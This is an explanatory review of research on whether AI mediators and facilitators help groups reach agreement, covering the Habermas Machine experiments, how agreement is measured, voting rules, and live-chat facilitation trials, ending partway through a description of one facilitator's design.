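# Do AI tools help people reach agreement? The evidence from deliberation, negotiation and diplomacy

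## What does it mean for an AI tool to help people agree, and how is it measured?

AI tools for reaching agreement are programs that help two or more people arrive at something they can all accept, such as a joint statement, a decision or the settlement of a dispute. Researchers were already building "group decision support systems" for meetings in the 1980s, but those ran on fixed rules and could do little with what people wrote. Newer tools can use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and so can read and write ordinary language. An LLM can take five people's paragraphs about a tax and write a reply that draws on all of them.

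Some tools pair the LLM with a reward model, which developers train on people's ratings of texts to predict how a person would rate a new text. Such a tool can write many drafts, predict how each group member would rate each draft, and show the group only the most promising one.

### The jobs these tools do

One way an AI tool can help people agree is by drafting a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly accept. Each member first writes down an opinion. An AI mediator, meaning an AI that takes in each party's views and proposes something all of them might accept, then writes the statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

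An AI facilitator takes part in a live discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that followed a three-person chat and could summarize it, encourage someone who had gone quiet to speak, or argue for an option the group was neglecting.

When thousands of people take part, nobody can read every contribution, so the tool's job is to sort them. The platform Polis asks participants to vote on one another's short comments, groups people who vote alike, and picks out comments that each group approves. Researchers call this bridging, which means favouring statements approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that adding a participant to such a system mostly takes more computing time, whereas traditional forums need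 venues and trained facilitators and can include at most a few hundred people.

Tools for negotiators differ mainly in whether the person or the AI makes the offer. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave players of a trading game access to three tools run by the same LLM. The advisor recommended an offer that the player could change, the coach commented on an offer the player had drafted, and the delegate made the offer itself, which the player could not veto.

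AI mediators also appear in disputes, where the parties already have a quarrel, for instance over an unpaid bill. Researchers have long studied this kind of mediation without AI. In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) identified consent as its essence. Unlike a judge, a mediator cannot impose an outcome and can only help the parties toward one that either of them may refuse. Finally, translation tools propose nothing, but they matter because people who share no language cannot negotiate without help, and a poor translation can leave both sides wrongly believing they have agreed to the same thing.

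### What counts as agreement

Studies of these tools measure at least seven different things, which are easy to confuse. An invented case shows how results can differ from one measure to another.

Five neighbours argue about closing their street to cars on Saturdays. Three want the closure, and two, who run the corner bakery, oppose it. An AI mediator reads their opinions and drafts the statement "Our street should be safe for children and good for its shops." All five say they agree. A researcher would record perfect endorsement, which is how strongly participants say they agree with a proposed statement. But the next morning, three neighbours still want the closure and two still oppose it. There has been no convergence, meaning movement of participants' own positions toward one another between surveys taken before and after the mediation.

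The neighbours' statement was vague enough for anyone to sign, but an endorsement can be meaningful even when people's views have not converged. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process that produced it was fair, even if it records a continuing disagreement. In their experiments, participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of discussion rounds. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original opinion did. The statement probably expressed most of what many participants already thought, in better words.

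Now suppose the neighbours vote. It is late, the bakers don't want to be awkward, and the closure passes 5 to 0. This unanimous vote is the group equivalent of a settlement between two parties, but nobody has changed their mind. It may also be a poor deal. The bakery shuts on Sundays, and the other three neighbours would have been just as happy with a Sunday closure, but nobody suggested it. The group has therefore missed some of the joint surplus, the total value that all parties gain from a deal. Zhu and colleagues report joint surplus as a share of the most a group could have gained if everyone's valuations had been public. Groups without AI in an earlier run of the same game averaged 0.537, so they missed nearly half of the possible surplus. The experimenters can calculate this share only because they assign each player's valuations, whereas on a real street nobody knows the maximum.

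The vote might also pick an option that doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose the neighbours want to prevent accidents, and one of them has seen figures showing that they all happen on weekday mornings but never mentions it. Psychologists recreate this situation in the hidden profile task, where a group can work out the best option only if members share facts that each holds alone. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five. In 254 of them, every member reported the same decision. But only 21 to 31% of groups chose the best option, depending on the kind of help they had.

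Satisfaction with the process is the easiest thing to measure in a survey, but people can enjoy a discussion without coming closer to agreement. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found that participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator although the facilitator did not significantly raise consensus. Enríquez and colleagues argue that satisfaction can even conflict with good deliberation, since people may prefer being validated to being challenged.

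Whether people keep an agreement takes the longest to measure, and research on AI tools can borrow methods from studies of court mediation. McEwen and Maiman interviewed people in Maine roughly four to eight weeks after their cases and asked whether the defendant had paid. If the debt was still open, they telephoned again six to eighteen months after the case. Defendants were nearly twice as likely to comply fully with a mediated settlement as with a judge's order. Results from other studies vary. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, in *What Difference Does ADR Make?* (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, the courts' term for mediation and similar methods), cite compliance rates for mediated agreements from 59% to 93%, and one study in which mediation did only marginally better than judgment. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*,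 which pools the results of many studies, reports settlement, fairness, satisfaction and compliance separately, as research on AI tools also needs to do.

### The group agreement index

Convergence needs a number, and Tessler and colleagues use one called the group agreement index. Before and after deliberating, each participant rates a position, such as "Taxes are too high", on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The index is the gap between the two camps:

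index = | share who agree − share who disagree | × 100

In a group of five split 3 to 2, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the index is 60 minus 40, or 20. A 4 to 1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Someone who answers "neutral" counts toward neither camp but still counts toward the group's size, so a group with four in favour and one neutral scores 80.

One person crossing from the minority to the majority in a group of five therefore adds 40 points. The index rose by about eight points on average after deliberation with the Habermas Machine, equivalent to a net gain of one such crossing for every five groups. The shift is real but smaller than the phrase "finding common ground" might suggest.

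The index doesn't register a move from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree", or which side the majority is on. A group that goes from 3 to 2 in favour to 3 to 2 against scores 20 both times, though its decision has flipped. An agreement score therefore can't rule out steering, which is a tool's influence on what a group decides rather than on whether it agrees. Random changes of mind also affect the score. If one member of a 3 to 2 group switches sides at random, the result is either 4 to 1 or 2 to 3, so the index rises to 60 or stays at 20. Such switching will raise the scores of evenly divided groups and lower those of unanimous ones.

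Parisi and colleagues had groups of three discuss how to divide a donation budget among charities. Each member wrote down a division before and after the discussion. The study's consensus score compares the disagreement among the three divisions with the disagreement expected by chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 25 is chance level. The score captures degrees of difference that a count of sides would miss. But it can't rise above 100, and the median group already scored 91.1 after its first discussion, which left an AI facilitator little to improve.

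### Compared with what?

A rise in any of these measures means little unless we know what would have happened without the AI tool. Which explanations a study can rule out depends on the comparison it uses.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether people converge simply because they read what others think. They had the members of 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions without a group statement, and the agreement index did not change. Exposure to other opinions alone therefore doesn't account for the eight points.

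Perhaps any reminder to share information would help as much as an AI facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues showed some groups a single fixed message at the start, encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Groups with an LLM facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, but only about 1.6 more than groups that had seen the message. The message alone might therefore produce nearly half of the apparent gain, although its own effect was not statistically significant. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) similarly compares an AI that helps people reflect before a discussion with a static reflection exercise and with no exercise.

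How tough a test a human mediator provides for an AI tool depends largely on who the mediator is. The mediators in the Habermas Machine trial were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and Alsobay and colleagues also used a lay participant as the facilitator. So when an AI outperforms human mediators in a study, those mediators are usually amateurs. Córdova and colleagues and Parisi and colleagues compared their tools with no facilitation, on the grounds that most meetings have no facilitator. That comparison is reasonable for testing whether a tool is better than nothing, but it doesn't help an organization decide whether to hire a professional facilitator instead, which commonly costs $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States.

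Random assignment matters as much as the choice of comparison. Zhu and colleagues took their figures for play without AI from an earlier experiment. They matched the recruitment, pay and interface, but any other difference between the two occasions could still have affected the result. Random assignment is harder in court studies because judges do not send cases to mediation at random. Charkoudian and colleagues worked around this in Maryland by drawing their comparison cases from the same courts on days when no mediator happened to be there.

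### Counting groups instead of people

Experiments of this kind have fewer data points than participants because each group produces only one decision. Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people, who formed 138 groups, 46 in each condition. Their main result is that 26 groups with an AI facilitator (56.5%) reached a correct unanimous vote, compared with 15 groups without one (32.6%).

The group is the right unit because its members influence one another. If one persuasive neighbour wins over the other four, that is one event, and an analysis that counts four independent conversions will mistake luck for evidence. A standard formula shows the cost. With N people in groups of size m, the effective sample is

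N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. At ρ = 0 all 414 participants count in full. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 207, and at ρ = 1 they are worth exactly 138, one per group. Alsobay and colleagues deal with the problem by averaging each group's survey answers into one.

This also affects how to read negative findings. Parisi and colleagues designed their larger study to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, 0.19 standard deviations, which by their formula required 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, roughly enough, but a single dropout makes a whole group unusable, and only 225 groups finished. With that number, the study had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.21. The shortfall is therefore minor, but the study could have missed a very small benefit.

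In bargaining, the rules of the game make players' results depend on one another. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, each trade changes the chips available for all later trades, including those of the player who took no part in it. An assistant that helps its own user earn more might do so at the others' expense or to their benefit, and researchers can tell which only by measuring the group's total.

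### When agreement is a bad sign

More agreement often isn't better, although the discussion so far has assumed it is. Groups are prone to premature consensus, in which they settle on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives and the quick agreement feels like harmony. Córdova and colleagues built their LLM facilitator to look for this. When members agreed quickly and nobody objected, it became more likely to play devil's advocate and propose another option. So a tool for helping people agree may have to slow them down first. Agreement can also reduce the variety of a group's views or wording, which researchers call homogenization.

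McEwen and Maiman judge whether consent in a forum is meaningful by how often people there turn down a tentative agreement. They accept that people settle under pressure and that weaker parties sometimes just give in. In Maine, about 35% of mediated cases ended without an agreement. This test was designed for courts but also suits AI mediators. By its standard, it would be worrying if everybody accepted an AI mediator's proposals.

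## Can an AI write a statement that a divided group accepts?

AI developers usually train an LLM to please a typical user, but when five people disagree about a tax, a statement that pleases one may annoy the rest. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained an LLM to write statements for the whole group. Their system was the forerunner of the Habermas Machine and already had most of its parts.

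The researchers, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and formed 746 small groups. Everyone wrote a short opinion on a policy question, such as whether to lower speed limits. An LLM called Chinchilla read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model used each member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the candidate with the highest average prediction. Members rated statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality, and the researchers used ratings from earlier groups to train both models.

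In each test round, one group worked on one question. Members disagreed about the question in roughly half of the rounds, and in 40.8% of those, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

An example in the paper shows what such a statement can leave out. One participant wanted lower speed limits to cut pollution and deaths. Another wanted some limits in built-up areas lowered and better enforced, and a third was mostly content. The AI wrote a statement that current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included something from each participant but left out the lower limits that two of the three had asked for.

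To test whether the system simply writes platitudes that anybody would sign, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the LLM's input. Those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the others did, but they rated the quality of the statements about the same. The lower agreement shows that the statements do respond to what people write. Half a point isn't a lot, though, so much of their appeal may come from content that most people would accept anyway.

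Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time. This comparison favored the system, because the people who wrote those opinions were arguing their own case and had no reason to look for a compromise. A fair test needed human writers who were given the same task as the AI.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler and colleagues, a team that included many of the same researchers, ran that test and published it in *Science* in October 2024. They named their AI mediator after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach agreement by giving one another reasons. In the Habermas Machine, however, members of a group never talk to one another. The AI hears from each of them privately and then makes a proposal, which professional mediators call caucus mediation. One question takes about 15 minutes:

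1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion, usually with a reason. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A version of Chinchilla, which the researchers trained on well-rated statements from earlier groups, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model, the personalized reward model, reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
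4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several winners, which the members then rate and rank themselves.
5. The members' favourite goes back to them, and each writes a private critique of it. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
6. Members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

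The reward model learned from pairs of statements that earlier participants had ranked. It gives each statement a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one statement to the other:

P(prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares every statement with every other in a head-to-head vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It picks a statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

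With this method, near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which matters because an LLM asked for 16 drafts may well produce several that are nearly the same. Suppose three members want a tax rise and two oppose it, and the drafts include three versions of "raise the tax" and one of "keep the tax". If everyone voted for a favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and "keep the tax" would win with two votes. In head-to-head votes, each version of "raise the tax" beats "keep the tax" by 3 to 2.

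In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, many of the same researchers credit the simulated election with most of the system's success (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, by contrast, training Chinchilla on good examples raised agreement more than choosing among its drafts did.

### Which statement should win?

The 2022 system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, whereas the Habermas Machine counts rankings. These rules can disagree. Suppose a group of five would rate two statements as follows, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 7 means "strongly agree":

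| Statement | Ratings by the five members | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

A ranked election picks A by 3 to 2. A rule that maximizes the average picks B, and so does a rule that maximizes the lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers both of the latter rules and everything between them:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

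The members' ratings are u₁ to uₙ, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest rating. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the rule multiplies the ratings together and takes the nth root. B wins at every α because it always scores 5, while A scores 4.6 at α = 0 and falls toward 1 as α grows.

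The ranked election gives each member one vote, so it treats them equally in that sense. But it picks A, which two people strongly reject, over B, which everybody accepts, since a rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". That is the wrong choice if the aim is a statement the whole group can live with. Developers who want a fair rule still have to decide what kind of fairness they mean, even if every member has an equal vote.

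There are still good reasons to count rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that averaging assumes one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. In the example, if A's three supporters falsely rated B at 1 instead of 5, B's average would fall to 2.6 and A would win. Exaggerating would gain them nothing in the ranked election, because only the order counts. Users of the Habermas Machine don't enter ratings into the simulated election, but under an averaging rule they could try to exaggerate by writing more extreme opinions.

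It is also unclear how often the choice of rule matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues compared several rules with human participants and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement, possibly because an LLM trained to write agreeable statements rarely writes one like A. The critique round may also help, since the two people who hate A can say so before the final vote.

A fair election rule can't make up for bad predictions, either. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare the reward model's predictions to voting and the election rule to counting the votes. If the predictions are wrong for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, the system will count their votes equally but record them wrongly. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct the model's predictions. If none of the 16 drafts reflects what a member thinks,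 good predictions and a good rule won't help that person much.

### Did it beat human mediators?

In 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues picked one member at random to be the mediator. The other five read one statement by that person and one by the Habermas Machine. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which are arguably a mediator's most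 important tasks.

The human mediators were laypeople, though a bonus of up to about half their base pay gave them a reason to try. The experiment also compared only first drafts, with no critique round, and a good human mediator might gain a lot from hearing what people dislike about a draft.

The Habermas Machine's statements improved when it revised them in response to critiques. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might like a revision just because it comes later and they have put work into it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI used them for only some of the statements. Members ranked those statements more highly, so the content of the critiques seems to matter. Nobody has shown whether a human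 mediator's statements would improve as much with the same critiques.

An exploratory analysis raises more doubt about how much the AI itself contributes. In rounds where the human mediator's statement won, members' views converged to a similar degree. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation rather than anything special about the AI. The evidence is limited, because members of these groups read both statements in every round, and either one could have influenced them. If the suggestion is right, the AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes, and doesn't need to be recruited or trained again for each new group.

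### Whose views moved, and whose views did the statement reflect?

The group agreement index rose by about eight points across the same three sets of groups. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two sets showed similar shifts. This is a stricter measure of agreement than the one behind the 40.8% that Bakker and colleagues reported, because it is based on people's positions on the question itself rather than their endorsement of a carefully worded statement.

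Many of the newly unanimous groups may have begun with a single dissenter. If all the additional unanimous groups in that set had started at 4 to 1, and so gained 40 points each, they would account for about 6 points of the set's 8.6-point average rise. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds. The more strongly they endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the others had thought at the start. This could be because a good statement changes minds, but people already moving towards the group's view may also have been more willing to endorse the statement. As the previous section described, groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge.

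Group members moved toward both the majority and the minority view, but more often toward the majority. At least some members disagreed at the start of 77% of rounds. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The statements themselves behaved differently. To measure where a statement stood, the researchers used a program that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line in this space from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" for each question, and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated the weight, w, that the statements gave to the minority:

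statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. On a line with the minority at 0 and the majority at 1, the statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64. This is probably because the first draft is closer to the majority's view, the minority objects, and the revision moves partway toward the minority.

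These weights are a fairly rough guide. Participants' positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in their survey positions. The weights also measure how far a statement leans toward yes or no, and a statement can lean toward the minority's side without including its main reason. Still, they are evidence against the simplest worry, that the AI just writes down what most people think.

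### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the system on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which selects members for citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, they did not hear from experts or examine evidence before deliberating.

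Groups again became less divided, by about as much as before. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also see whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
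| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions, so one of the weaker results could easily be due to chance. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

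On asylum, support crossed 50%, which would have changed the result of a vote. To test whether the AI had swayed people, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when the AI's statements favored it. They found no statistically significant link, though the estimate was slightly positive. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without AI, so the shifts could have come simply from spending a quarter of an hour thinking about an issue such as prisons and reading a balanced paragraph about it.

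### Tests with newer models

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and a newer LLM might do the job without special training. Tessler and colleagues tested this by giving only instructions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Their smaller, specially trained model did better. Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute this mainly to its reward model, which had learned from people's preferences on this exact task. LLMs have improved so much since 2024 that the result may no longer hold.

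Later tests have mostly used AI judges in place of people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used small open models, including Google's Gemma 2, to compare the Habermas Machine's procedure with a simpler one called best-of-N, which writes N drafts and keeps the best-scoring one. On a measure of how poorly a statement fits the least satisfied member, best-of-N did better at every number of drafts. The Habermas procedure didn't clearly improve with more drafts. With Gemma, it scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty (lower is better). This fits the example of statements A and B, since a ranked election isn't designed to protect the least satisfied member. But a model calculated the scores, and real members might have felt differently.

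*Habermolt* (2026) shows how sensitive such scores can be to the choice of model. It describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and it compares several ways of writing a consensus statement across ten deliberations. The researchers first used a single OpenAI model as the judge, but the results varied considerably depending on whether an OpenAI or a Google model had written each statement. They then had one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, write all the statements, and used two judges.

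Replacing the participants with AI is even riskier. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used LLM agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each agent with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Depending on the agents' settings, the simulated groups reached full consensus about 34 or 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Agreeing on a puzzle is different from endorsing a statement about asylum, but a researcher who tested an AI mediator on simulated citizens could easily overestimate how well it works. There still seems to be no independent replication of the Habermas Machine results with human groups and a current LLM.

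### Is agreement the right target?

Several critics accept the results but think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. They start from the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that a collective decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, and not just because it adds up people's preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If so, a machine that finds the most popular wording may skip the reasoning that makes a decision legitimate.

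Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes the most detailed version of this case. It argues that the Habermas Machine limits participants to writing opinions and rating statements in private, so they never have to defend a view or answer somebody else's. The machine tries to satisfy the preferences people already have, whereas deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. It also can't conclude that a group's positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers have misread Habermas. On this reading, Habermas thinks that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it, and he even calls consensus "unattainable". Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* also questions the nature of AI-generated agreement. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's worry as a conflict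 between optimizing for consensus and people's freedom to reason things out together.

The complaint about fixed preferences is only partly right, because some participants did change their positions, even though the researchers trained the system only to win endorsement. Critics can fairly object that these participants changed their positions without arguing with anybody. But the experiments can't show whether a conversation would have worked better, because none of the groups had one. The comparison groups only read and rated one another's opinions.

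The complaint about irreconcilable positions is stronger. Members can give a statement a low rating, but the procedure always picks a winner, and they cannot reject it and declare that they disagree. The Habermas Machine therefore has no refusal rate like the one McEwen and Maiman used to judge consent in court mediation. Adding a "none of these" option to the final vote would be an easy way to measure refusals.

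In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra is more concerned with how participants feel about one another. Face-to-face deliberation can build trust, respect and empathy, often through the friction that the Habermas Machine removes. Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with. Sætra argues that without such a measure, it is hard to tell real engagement from an illusion of consensus, and the system risks becoming a "consensus machine".

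Participants' trust in the AI could also have affected the results. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it is. Its designers had to choose a ranking method and a way to train the models, and different choices could have produced different statements. Researchers could test for this effect by showing people the same statement and telling only half of them that an AI wrote it.

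Alongside the original paper, *Science* also published *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary by the political scientists Nyhan and Titiunik. The point in its title applies even if every result holds up, because a government can learn from a group statement what some citizens could accept and still ignore it.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that they are aiming for common ground, a looser idea than consensus. They borrow the term from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they privately believe it. A statement of common ground could set out where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and so give a later vote or negotiation a clear agenda. The researchers also say that people should treat the AI's statements as proposals to revise or reject, not as binding policy.

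The researchers also concede to critics that private, digital deliberation may fail to build trust, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without that trust. But they note that privacy frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, hardly any felt pushed toward a view, and many said they had learned about other people's views. This partly answers Sætra, though people can learn what their opponents think without coming to respect them. The researchers leave open whether people would be as sincere if a real decision depended on the statement.

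Their reply describes what the system could do better than what it was trained to do. The reward model predicts which statement a person will prefer, so a draft that spells out a disagreement wins only if members happen to like it. Zaghouani proposes changing the target itself. The AI would still get credit for endorsement, but also for covering every cluster of opinion and representing minority views, and it would lose credit for leaving out important criticisms:

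score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Zaghouani proposes a design, not yet tested with a group, in which the participants' representatives would help to set the weights before the discussion began. Members could also ask where any clause came from. The system would rewrite the clause without a given person's contribution and compare the two versions, much as Bakker and colleagues did when they left out whole opinions. A member who felt misrepresented could then challenge the clause.

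## Does AI help a group while it is discussing?

People who use the Habermas Machine write to an AI and never to one another. Facilitating a live discussion is harder, because an AI that steps in while people are talking can easily disrupt them. Three randomized trials of AI facilitators in live text chats had mixed results. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but made no better decisions. Parisi and colleagues found no significant gain in consensus. Córdova and colleagues found that groups with an AI facilitator were more likely to choose the right answer unanimously.

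The trials suggest that an AI facilitator can help group members pool what they know, at least when they have a clear rule for telling which answer is right. None shows that it helps people with different goals reach agreement.

### How a hidden profile fools a group

Two of the trials used the hidden profile task, in which each member holds facts that the others need. The version by Córdova and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Three people choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate has a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone sees four of the attributes, and each member also sees two that nobody else does. This is where the exceptional ratings are:

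| Who can see them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second member only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third member only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A should win, but the first member sees three exceptional ratings for A, the second sees three for B, and the third sees three for C, so each starts out favouring a different candidate.

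The members have to name specific attributes. If each one says only "my candidate is exceptional in three areas", they are all telling the truth, but nobody learns anything. If they add up the totals on their three sheets, C wins with 7, against 6 for A and 5 for B, because the sum counts C's two publicly known strengths three times. Even when members name attributes, A and B tie at three each if the third member stays quiet. That member came in favouring C, so has little reason to mention that A is exceptional at collaborations.

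Groups often get such tasks wrong. They tend to discuss facts that everyone already has, quieter members keep what they know to themselves, and the group settles on an early favourite.

### More facts but no better decisions

In a harder version by Alsobay and colleagues, groups of five had ten minutes to pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, using 30 facts about the cities. If a good fact counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts among the members so that Myloria looked best to all five, and nobody had a reason to argue for Eldoron.

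OpenAI's GPT-4o facilitated 70 of the groups. It posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever someone addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everybody shared what they knew and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. A human participant facilitated each of another 70 groups with the same instructions. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities.

The AI was better than these untrained human facilitators at getting people to share what they knew. Groups with the AI mentioned about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. One likely reason is that the AI called on people by name. On average, 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, 47% of the groups with a human facilitator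 and 39% of the groups with no help.

Participants rated the AI better than human facilitators at getting people to share and at summarizing, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Some participants liked the AI's reminders to speak up, while one felt "a bit pressured" and singled out.

The extra facts didn't lead to better choices. Eldoron won in 23% of groups with the AI, 30% with a human facilitator, 21% with only a reminder to share, and 31% with no help. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

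To see where the groups went wrong, the researchers counted the good and bad facts about each city that came up in each discussion and worked out which city the count favoured. It favoured Eldoron, the best choice, in 63% of the groups with AI help and 60% of those without. Many of the AI-assisted groups had therefore discussed enough facts to identify the best city but didn't choose it. The AI's extra facts, about three out of a possible 30, had hardly changed which city the evidence favoured.

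Groups' choices also correlated much more strongly with the facts about Myloria than with the facts about Eldoron. This is consistent with people continuing to judge new information by how it affected their first favourite, but does not prove it.

The count treats every fact as equally important, so a group that cares most about the weather could reasonably choose a different option. But the researchers cite a review of 24 earlier studies in which groups were much more likely to choose the intended option when all members had every fact from the start. The low success rates therefore probably reflect a failure to pool and use information, not just different priorities.

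### An AI that picks its moment

Córdova and colleagues designed their facilitator to speak only when it seemed likely to help. It worked like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
2. When it finds one, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. They are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message that argues for another candidate.
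3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message. Otherwise the system posts nothing.
4. If somebody has posted in the meantime, the system throws the message away and starts again with the updated chat.

GPT-5 was given written guidance on how to score each kind of message. A summary should score high when members are discussing several attributes at once or repeating themselves. A nudge should score high when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten messages or has praised a candidate without naming any attributes. A devil's advocate message should score high when all three members agree quickly and nobody objects. Each score should drop if the AI recently sent the same kind of message.

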